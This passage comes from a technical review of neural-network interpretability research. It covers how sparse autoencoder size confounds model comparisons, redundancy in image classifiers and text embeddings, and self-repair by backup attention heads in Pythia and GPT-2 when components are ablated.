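*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects on more than 200 SAEs. Increasing the number of units from about 4,000 to 65,000 on the same language model generally improved reconstruction and made individual units easier to explain. But for most SAE designs, the larger SAEs were worse at isolating a concept in a few units. Part of the reason is absorption, in which a specific unit fires instead of a general one on some inputs. For example, a unit for "starts with S" may fire on 95% of such words but not on the rest, where units for particular words fire instead. If researchers use a larger SAE for a larger model, they can mistake these changes for effects of model size.

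Using the same number of SAE units for every model creates the opposite problem. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its SAEs have 16,384 units, with about 20 active at a time, and also learn how long each feature tends to stay active as the model reads. Features stayed active longer in larger models. The rank correlation between model size and median duration (1 would be a perfect match in order) was 0.93 across all ten models and 0.89 within Pythia.

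This may show that larger models keep track of context over longer stretches of text, which would fit Conklin's results. But the SAEs' 16,384 units are 21 times the width of the smallest Pythia model and only about three times the width of the largest. An SAE with relatively few units may concentrate on broad features such as the topic, which last longer than features for individual words. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Repeating it with several SAE sizes per model would help, because if the trend comes from the language models, it should remain when SAE size is a fixed multiple of model width.

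Using ready-made SAEs makes the comparison even harder. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a research post, compares published SAEs for GPT-2 small and the 9 billion parameter Gemma 2. A text sample activated about 1% of the SAE units for GPT-2 and 7–38% for Gemma. The post interprets this as a denser representation in the larger model, but the difference could equally reflect how the two sets of SAEs were built, because their developers control the number of active units.

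A small model may also lack the concept being tested. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of their results for the 2 billion parameter Gemma 2 didn't hold for the 160 million parameter Pythia model. They think the smaller model probably represents the tested concepts, such as professions and spelling, only weakly. A low score could then mean either that the SAE failed to find the concept or that there was little to find. Even the Gemma model had enough knowledge for only one of the available question sets in a test of removing knowledge from a model.

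### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

The evidence suggests that small models represent some of the same concepts as large ones, but with more noise. Stored facts probably overlap more in smaller models, combinations of tokens are harder to separate, and the smaller Gemma has a noisier version of the larger one's country mechanism. But small models also have coarser concepts and lack some altogether. Superposition doesn't account for these differences, because no decoder could recover information the model never stored. A researcher studying a small model therefore can't expect to find all of a large model's concepts in it.

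These comparisons also do not show that larger models have less superposition overall. The superposition may have moved to rarer features that nobody tested, as in the capacity example from the toy networks. Measuring the total would require a reliable count of features at each size.

Small models are still useful for developing methods and for studying common features. Features for parts of speech and familiar compounds look much the same across a hundredfold range of Pythia model sizes, so there's little reason to study them in a large model first. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold for GPT-4, a leading model at the time, but conceded that they might have missed something essential to the largest models. The largest model they studied was less than a tenth the size of the leading ones.

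The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over, as the 40-fold difference for the French neuron shows. The ranking of research tools can also change. In Gemma 2, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs designed to learn general and specific features together were better at removing an unwanted cue, such as a person's gender, from a classifier meant to predict professions. This advantage disappeared in the small Pythia model, so a team that chose a tool by testing only on Pythia could have chosen the wrong one for Gemma 2.

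Failing to find a concept in a small model is weak evidence about a large one. Before comparing the two, researchers should check that both can perform a task that requires the concept, and then test a prediction from the small model on at least one larger model in the same family. If the small model fails the task, studying it won't reveal how a model that succeeds represents the concept.

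## Duplicate neurons, spare dimensions and similar layers in intact networks

Sparse probes can miss redundant neurons, so other researchers have looked for redundancy directly by testing how much of a layer they can ignore, counting the directions its activations use, and comparing neighbouring layers.

### Copies in the last layer of image classifiers

The clearest evidence of duplication comes from the wide image classifiers of Doimo and colleagues, in which a random selection of neurons from the last hidden layer could replace the whole layer. The researchers tested 500 selections of each size, setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero without retraining the network.

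Above a critical size, a random selection made about as many errors on new images as a complete network trained at that width. Dividing the layer's width by the critical size gives the number of separate groups that could each do the whole job:

| Task | Width of last layer | Neurons per group (approx.) | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | 100 | 5 |
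| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

A wider layer has more groups, in proportion to its width, because the size of a group depends on the task.

Doimo and colleagues tested whether the groups carry the same information by using a linear map to predict the whole layer's activations from each selection. Selections above the critical size predicted them almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Smaller selections left larger, correlated errors, as expected if they lacked whole features.

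The copies appeared only when training included weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training images. On CIFAR-10, one network reached that point after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, random selections of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero errors, and performance on new images improved slightly. Widening only the last layer of an otherwise narrow network didn't produce copies.

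The copies were also absent in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer misclassified about 8% of the training images, and half of those neurons weren't enough to reconstruct the rest. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once and never predict it perfectly, so they don't meet the zero-error condition either. The image results are therefore weak evidence that a large language model would contain whole groups of duplicate neurons.

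### When more copies stop helping

Copies improve accuracy by averaging out noise, but only the noise they don't share. Suppose n copies of a feature each carry its value plus noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two copies has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

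If the noise is independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls as 1/n. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ².

| Copies | Variance left, ρ = 0 | Variance left, ρ = 0.1 | Variance left, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 50.5% |

If the copies have a correlation of 0.1, no number of them can do better than ten independent copies. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two independent copies.

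Some correlation between the copies' errors seems unavoidable inside a single network. All the neurons in a layer receive the same activations from the layer before, so an earlier error can reach every copy. Doimo and colleagues found near-zero correlations, but this doesn't rule out shared errors, because they compared each group's prediction with the full layer, and an error that affects every neuron in the layer would be present in both.

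Doimo and colleagues compared the error of a selection of neurons with that of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. The excess error fell as one over the square root of the selection's size, the rate at which independent noise averages out. But classification error doesn't have to fall at the same rate as the noise. Geiger and colleagues had found that the excess error fell as one over the width in networks trained without weight decay. Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay may explain the difference.

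### Spare neurons that aren't copies

A layer can have a spare neuron even if no two of its neurons are alike. Suppose a layer carries two quantities, a and b, and has three neurons with activations a, b and a + b. Any two of the neurons are enough to recover both quantities, so any one of the three is spare. If the third neuron carried an unrelated quantity c instead, a task that needed all three quantities would need all three neurons.

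The diffuse redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found seems to be of this kind. Many different random subsets of a layer's neurons were each enough for a task. In ResNet50's last layer, a random selection of more than about a fifth of the neurons did about as well as the same number of directions along which the activations varied most.

Their results for several image classifiers give a rough count of how many neurons each task needs. These are the numbers of random neurons that preserve 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

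| Model | Width of last layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | about 100 | about 260 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | about 200 | about 1,640 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | about 100 | about 1,020 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | about 200 | about 820 |

Classifying CIFAR-10 images takes 100 to 200 neurons in every model, although the widest layer is eight times as wide as the narrowest. Most of the extra width is therefore spare for this task. Telling 102 kinds of flower apart takes more neurons, and the number varies much more between models.

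These models differ in more than width, so Nanda and colleagues also retrained ResNet50 with narrower last layers. The redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer shrank, and with only eight neurons, nearly all of them were necessary. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and should encourage a network to spread information across many neurons, made almost no difference. Width therefore seems to matter more here than pressure to make spare copies.

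Unlike in the experiment with duplicate groups, Nanda and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for every selection of neurons. This showed that the information was still available, but accuracy might have fallen much more with the network's original output weights. The drop in average accuracy also understates the damage to a few classes, which accounted for most of the loss.

### Cutting dimensions from text embeddings

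A text embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which other programs use to classify texts, group them by topic or retrieve the documents closest to a query. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on 26 tasks. Removing up to half of the dimensions at random lowered retrieval and classification scores by less than 10%. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) found that random removal does minimal harm until about 70% of the dimensions are gone.

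Deeper cuts affect some tasks much more than others. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first dimensions of each vector and found that randomly chosen dimensions gave similar results. Classification scores for one model they tested, gte-Qwen2, hardly fell when they kept only eight of its 3,584 dimensions. With two, it scored 76.3, slightly more than a smaller model, E5-large, scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Retrieval scores fell more, by about 1.5 points at 512 dimensions and further with each additional cut.

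Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compressed the vectors further by storing each number in fewer bits. At 0.01% of the original storage, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. It kept 52% of its retrieval score at 0.1% of the storage, and 96% at 1%.

A cut to 0.01% leaves about 11 bits per text, enough for 2,048 codes, which makes the gap less surprising. Four of the five classification tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, which need only one well-chosen bit. Retrieval has to distinguish each document from all the others, and in a large collection many documents would share a code. A classification score that stays high after such a cut therefore mostly reflects how little information the task requires, and is poor evidence that the embedding stored the same information many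 times.

Instructions can change how much of the space a model uses. Tsukagoshi and Sasano gave gte-Qwen2 the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting vectors, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe their arrangement. It was about 22 with instructions for classification and 11 for clustering, but 32 to 38 for retrieval and for judging whether sentences are similar. The tasks with lower intrinsic dimension generally performed better after the cuts, although classification tolerated deeper cuts than clustering despite its higher intrinsic dimension.

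Some researchers have suggested that randomly removing dimensions from an embedding has little effect because the embedding uses its space ineffectively. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) dispute this. The retrieval results give their view some support, because dimensions that are useless for sorting reviews can still help to find a particular document.

### Faint directions in wider layers

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained language models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and varied the width of their feed-forward layers, the blocks of neurons that process each token separately. The narrowest layers had as many neurons as the token vector has dimensions, and the widest had eight times as many.

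For each layer they calculated how much the activations varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Call these variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let p_i be each one's share of the total. They then counted the directions in use in two ways:

$$\text{hard rank} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{soft rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both ranks equal k. They differ when some directions have much less variance than others. For example, a layer with ten directions of variance 1 and 1,000 of variance 0.001 has a hard rank of 12 and a soft rank of 21. Doubling the number of low-variance directions raises the hard rank to 14 and the soft rank to 38.

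In the 130-million-parameter model, making the layers eight times wider raised the soft rank from 135 to 1,257 and the hard rank from 14 to 53. Across the three model sizes, the soft rank grew roughly in proportion to width, with exponents of 0.87 to 1.07, while the hard rank grew more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.60. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds low-energy directions, along which the activations vary little.

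However, the trend in the hard rank is very noisy. In the largest model, it fell from 59 to 23 when the layers widened from five to six times the token width, then rose to 66 at seven times. The reported uncertainty ranges for all three exponents include 1, so the hard rank may also grow in proportion to width. The soft rank is higher than the hard rank at every width, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that the two grow at different rates.

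Wider layers improved at least some of the models. In a version of the 250-million-parameter model that normalised its weights to keep training stable, widening the layers from one to four times the token width reduced perplexity from 28.9 to 24.3. The extra neurons also add parameters, so this doesn't show that the faint directions caused the improvement, and they could still be waste.

Low-variance directions could also hold rare features. An on/off feature that is active with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a feature active on half of all tokens and about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, for a feature active on one token in 10,000, even if the rare feature matters a great deal whenever it appears. Jha and Reagen cite work by Staats and colleagues that found that small singular values, which correspond to the faint directions of a weight matrix, encode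 critical information in trained transformers.

But the number of faint directions would also grow in proportion to width if every neuron added a little independent noise, even with no additional features. Variance alone can't distinguish noise from rare features. One test would be to remove the faint directions from a trained model and compare the change in loss on common and rare words. The loss should rise mainly on rare words and unusual contexts if the directions hold rare features, and should change little anywhere if they are mostly noise. Jha and Reagen suggest that designers could prune the faint directions, but this test would be worth running first.

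### Layers that average one another's errors

Layers can also be redundant. When Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of the Chinchilla models, the depth term had an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, so this part of the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They considered three ways layers could work together to produce this relationship.

In composition, each layer builds on the previous one to produce a more abstract representation. Simple inputs should then need fewer layers, and a deeper model should add new stages to those in a shallower one. In smooth refinement, the layers move the activation vector along a continuous path, and more layers mean smaller steps. In averaging, each layer makes a separate noisy estimate of roughly the same change, and the errors partly cancel.

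Liu and colleagues compared these possibilities with real models by measuring the angle through which each layer turned the activation vector. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents, and their vectors stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

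They reject composition as the main explanation because few tokens stopped early and deeper models made smaller changes throughout the middle layers. They also argue against smooth refinement, which would make neighbouring layers' changes point in similar directions. In the models, these changes were only weakly correlated.

The loss should also fall with depth at a different rate in each case. If each of ℓ layers makes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors add up to about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error, so averaging gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. With smooth refinement, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². These errors add up to about 1/ℓ^(3/2), so the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ³.

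Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the 128 layers all had the same weights, which produces a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the trained networks showed the same small, weakly correlated changes as the language models.

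Liu and colleagues' case against smooth refinement is weaker than these results suggest. On targets that put most of their probability on a few outcomes, the networks with a smooth path to imitate also had an exponent of about 1, because they hadn't finished training. Next-token prediction often has such targets, and developers don't usually train language models until the loss stops falling. The exponent alone therefore can't rule out smooth refinement, so the argument depends mainly on the directions of the changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

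The layers also aren't copies in the ordinary sense. If every layer contributed the same change plus a little noise, neighbouring changes would point in nearly the same direction, but they are only weakly correlated. Each layer's own error must therefore be large compared with what the layers share, so a single layer would be a poor substitute for the whole set. Under the averaging formula, an error common to all the layers wouldn't shrink with depth, and it would appear in the fit as part of the loss that doesn't depend on depth.

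A limited form of composition could still occur between groups of layers. Liu and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the landmark's name corrupted, then restored the original activation vectors one at a time. Restoring a vector helped the model predict "Seattle" when the vector was in either of two separate groups of layers. They interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the landmark and the later one as extracting the city. Averaging could happen within each group while the two groups do different jobs. A deeper model would then have more layers per job.

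### Similar layers with a single point of failure

A copy protects a network only if it survives whatever damages the original and later layers can use it. Measurements of similarity don't test either condition, and a newly trained classifier may recover information that the original network couldn't use. Doimo and colleagues came closest to a direct test because they deleted neurons without retraining, but they did this in the last hidden layer, where only the output weights had to work with the remaining neurons.

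The diffusion language model LLaDA-8B, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several rounds, shows that similarity between layers can be misleading. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found that the model's early layers had almost identical activation vectors, even when more than 15 layers apart, so they looked highly redundant by the usual measure.

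Much of the similarity came from one dimension with an extremely large activation. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which a single large shared value can dominate. For example, if two vectors both have the value 10 in one dimension, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each have length 1, the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, so the vectors look almost identical even though they have nothing else in common.

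When Conzelmann and colleagues removed that dimension from LLaDA, the model's accuracy on a small set of school maths problems fell from 83% to zero, and it repeated the same word over and over. Removing the most active dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model with nearly the same architecture, lowered its accuracy only from 83% to 79%. LLaDA's early layers were still more alike than Llama's when the comparison left out the dominant dimension. Its layers therefore did overlap, but the overlap couldn't replace the one dimension they all depended on.

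## What happens when parts of a small or a large model are removed

Ablation, or removing parts of a model, tests redundancy more directly than comparing activations, but the result can be misleading because the remaining components may compensate. Researchers first saw this compensation clearly in GPT-2 small, on a task that involved choosing between two names.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes the earlier example about John giving someone a drink. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The margin is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences,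 GPT-2 small's margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads counteract the name movers, which lowers the margin.

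Most of these jobs had several heads doing them, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who is who. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now supplied the right name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

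Only four of the backups behaved much like the main name movers. Two others copied both names equally, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backups to form, since a model trained with random parts switched off would benefit from spares.

### Self-repair in other models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one layer at a time. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the leading token's logit with how much that logit fell when the layer was removed.

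"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that after an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. This is the Hydra effect, named after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and after the removal they lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

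Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in every model family they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

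Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization, in which a transformer divides its final activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length before computing the logits. Removing a head that points the same way as the other components shortens the vector, so dividing by the smaller number increases the remaining components' contributions to the logits. If the length falls by 2% and the right token's logit was 15, this restores about 0.3 of the logit. Rushing and Nanda estimated that the effect can offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider the figure rough.

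They also found that individual neurons in the feed-forward layers contribute to the change. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other part has taken over the head's work.

### Equal damage in models of different sizes

In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues published the most direct test of whether self-repair changes with size. They tested six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the names task. All six preferred the right name on at least 99% of prompts, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05, so the comparison isn't distorted by small models that can't do the task.

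They identified the heads that retrieve the right name, set their outputs to zero in order of importance, and accounted for the result with the identity

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The deficit, D, is what the removed heads had directly contributed to the margin. The released suppression, R, arises because some heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. The backup response, B, is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers. N is the effect of the final normalization. The harm, H, is the amount by which the margin falls, which is the part of the deficit that R, B and N don't offset.

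The identity is bookkeeping and holds by definition. It is useful because models can have the same deficit and differ in everything else. Here is how it works out for a deficit of 0.5 logits:

| Term (logits) | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit, D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Released suppression, R | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Backup and normalization, B + N | about 0.19 | about 0.07 |
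| Harm, H | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |

The smaller model made up the whole deficit and ended with a slightly larger margin than before, while the larger model made up only about a quarter of it.

In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues chose which heads to remove using one set of 1,000 prompts, then measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. The deficits were all close to 0.8 logits:

| Parameters | D | R | B | N | H | Share of deficit that became harm |
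|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | none |
| 1.0 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | none |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | none |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

Of the six models, only the three smallest recovered completely, which looks more like a step than a gradual decline. The step coincides with a change in depth, since the smaller models have 16 to 24 layers and the larger ones have 32 or 36. The 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models have the same depth and number of heads, but the share that became harm rose from 54% in the first to 68% in the second. This is the best evidence here for an effect of width, though it comes from one pair of models.

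Released suppression mattered a great deal in the smallest model but hardly at all in the 1.0 and 1.4 billion parameter models, where other components made up for the loss. Gupta and colleagues attribute the overall decline partly to reduced suppression, but this can't explain why those two models recovered and the larger ones didn't.

The word "brittle" in the paper's title is also rather strong for this task. The 12-billion-parameter model's average margin in favor of the right name fell by 0.58, from 4.32 to 3.74, so the right name was still well ahead.

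The result is compatible with the finding that removing the French neuron did far less damage in a large Pythia model than in a small one, because Gupta and colleagues removed as much as it took to cause equal damage. A larger model can be harder to damage and still recover less of a given loss.

### Many backup heads, little net effect

The largest model's backup response was small but spread over many heads. Gupta and colleagues found the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the positive responses to the damage, then held those heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. The set contained one head in the 1.0-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

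Blocking the large model's 34 backup heads raised the harm by 0.30 logits, so these heads did protect the model. Yet the net response of all the remaining attention heads, excluding the suppression heads, had been only 0.07. When the researchers blocked both the backup and the suppression heads, the harm in each of the three largest models exceeded the original deficit, so some of the remaining components increased the harm.

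Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the responses partly cancel. For example, if the backup heads add 0.30 and other heads subtract 0.23, the net response is 0.07. Opposing changes may be more likely when 34 heads respond instead of one. They haven't tested this conjecture, and the two measurements don't have to match exactly, because blocking a head also affects the layers after it. The protective effect also shows no clear trend with model size. It was largest in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where blocking 19 heads added 0.84 logits of harm.

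The number of backup heads is also less striking as a share of all the heads in each model. The 410-million-parameter model had nine backup heads out of 384, and the 12-billion-parameter model had 34 out of 1,440, which is slightly over 2% in both. Only the model with a single backup head departs from this share.

Gupta and colleagues separately suggest that the suppression may be a correction that small models need because they overshoot their final margin. When a part is removed, this correction can weaken and incidentally offset some of the loss. In the smallest model, the suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin. In the largest they subtract 0.2, or 5%, so weaker suppression can restore much less. Measured after every layer, the margin in the four smaller models rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the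 output.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together in the four models that had usable versions saved during training, but the researchers didn't intervene on either. The overshoot also disappeared from the averages at every model size when they compared the right name with all other tokens instead of just the wrong name.

### Other models and other kinds of damage

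Gupta and colleagues checked part of the result in four models from another family, OPT, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Released suppression again offset less of a 0.5-logit deficit in the larger models, and in the largest it offset none of it.

Another experiment damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights in only 4 bits. The share of the deficit that the model did not offset rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In OPT it rose from 41% to 98%. The smallest Pythia model had completely offset a similar deficit when the heads were removed entirely, so the amount of repair depends on the kind of damage as well as on the model.

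A third check involved switching off half of the attention heads. When the selection included many of the ten most important retrieval heads, the remaining network still repaired some of the loss, but less in larger models. With more typical random selections, repair stayed near zero and showed no consistent trend. The pattern may have been weaker because removing half of the heads can also remove the backups.

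These results come from one task, with prompts built from 30 templates, and one training run at each model size. The checks also left the suppression heads intact, which real compression wouldn't do. The results are good evidence that repair in a small model doesn't guarantee repair in a large one, but only tests on other tasks could show that larger models generally repair themselves less.

### Backups or counterweights?

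Released suppression occurs when removing part of a model also removes the suppression that opposed it. This isn't redundancy in the usual sense, because the model has no second source of the lost information. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. They call the components involved counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They set the core's signal to several levels, rather than only removing it as an ordinary ablation would. They call these levels doses and write them as λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information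 about truth, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement.

If a later component were a dormant spare, its contribution should stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions changed approximately along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope, γ, is negative for a counterweight. For example, a neuron with own = 0 and γ = −0.4 contributes −0.4 logits in the intact model, so it opposes the correct answer. Removing the core's signal brings the neuron's contribution to zero. An experimenter who looks only at the total sees 0.4 logits of apparent repair, even though the neuron hasn't taken on a new function.

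Of the 81 later neurons and directions tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In each model, lines fitted at three doses explained 65–91% of the variation at two further doses. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test on the names task followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch from dormant to active. But a negative slope doesn't by itself show that a component opposed the answer in the intact model. With own = 1 and γ = −0.4, a component contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.0 after the signal is gone. It helps in both cases and helps more when something fails, which is close to what people normally mean by a backup. The backup name movers seem to behave this way as a group. Gong and colleagues found that their combined direct contribution to the margin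 was 0.57 in the intact model and rose to 1.68 without the three main heads.

The two groups of researchers measured contributions differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Ahmad and colleagues' definition of "counterweight" covers both components that suppress the correct answer less after another part is removed and components that support it more. Only the second kind provides redundancy. Gupta and colleagues' backup term could also include both kinds. Removing the component from the intact model could distinguish them, because the answer should improve if the component was suppressing it and get slightly worse if the component was supporting it.

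Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components whose output weights favoured or disfavoured words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks or components. Their four models are also too similar in size to show whether larger models have fewer counterweights.

### Finding backups after the main heads are gone

Since removing one component at a time can make both a main head and its backup look unimportant, Gong and colleagues proposed a method in July 2026 that measures every candidate twice. Let S be a set of main heads that the researcher already knows about. The score of a candidate head u is

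$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

Each effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities, regardless of direction. An irrelevant head has little effect whether or not S is present, and a head that matters equally in both conditions has a growth of zero. A backup scores highly because it matters much more once S is removed. A brake that only weakens when S is removed matters less, so the method shouldn't mistake it for a backup.

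The new method was tested on the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, to see whether it would find the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that measured only the intact model scored 67%, and guessing would score 50%. Removing three unrelated heads instead, which did similar damage to the output, lowered the new method's score to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much the output is damaged.

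To confirm that the selected heads compensate for the removed name movers, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

The method works less well outside this well-studied example. Across 12 tests involving several kinds of heads, higher scores went with more repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads were always more useful than random ones, but they beat a tougher comparison set in only five. The researcher also has to know the main heads first, so the method is hard to use on a concept whose location in the model is unknown.

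### A few neurons that a model can't lose

Self-repair has limits, and removing a few neurons can disable a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of neurons with this effect. They added random noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons in each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Three of the largest models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge.

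Most of these neurons were in the early or late layers, in the step that writes a feed-forward block's result back into the token's vector. Their number didn't depend on model size in any obvious way. Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had 4, 4, 5 and 7 of them. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, each had 3, while the one with 32 billion had 45.

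Qin and colleagues also removed every combination of the four critical neurons in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

The four neurons, which they describe as a cooperating unit, look more like four backups for the same essential function, because the model doesn't collapse as long as any one of them remains. If each neuron were necessary, removing any one would cause the collapse. As with the name movers, testing the neurons one at a time would make all of them seem nearly worthless.

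Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight from some models can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Llama-7B produced gibberish after the removal, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, according to Apple's summary of the work, *The “Super Weight”*.

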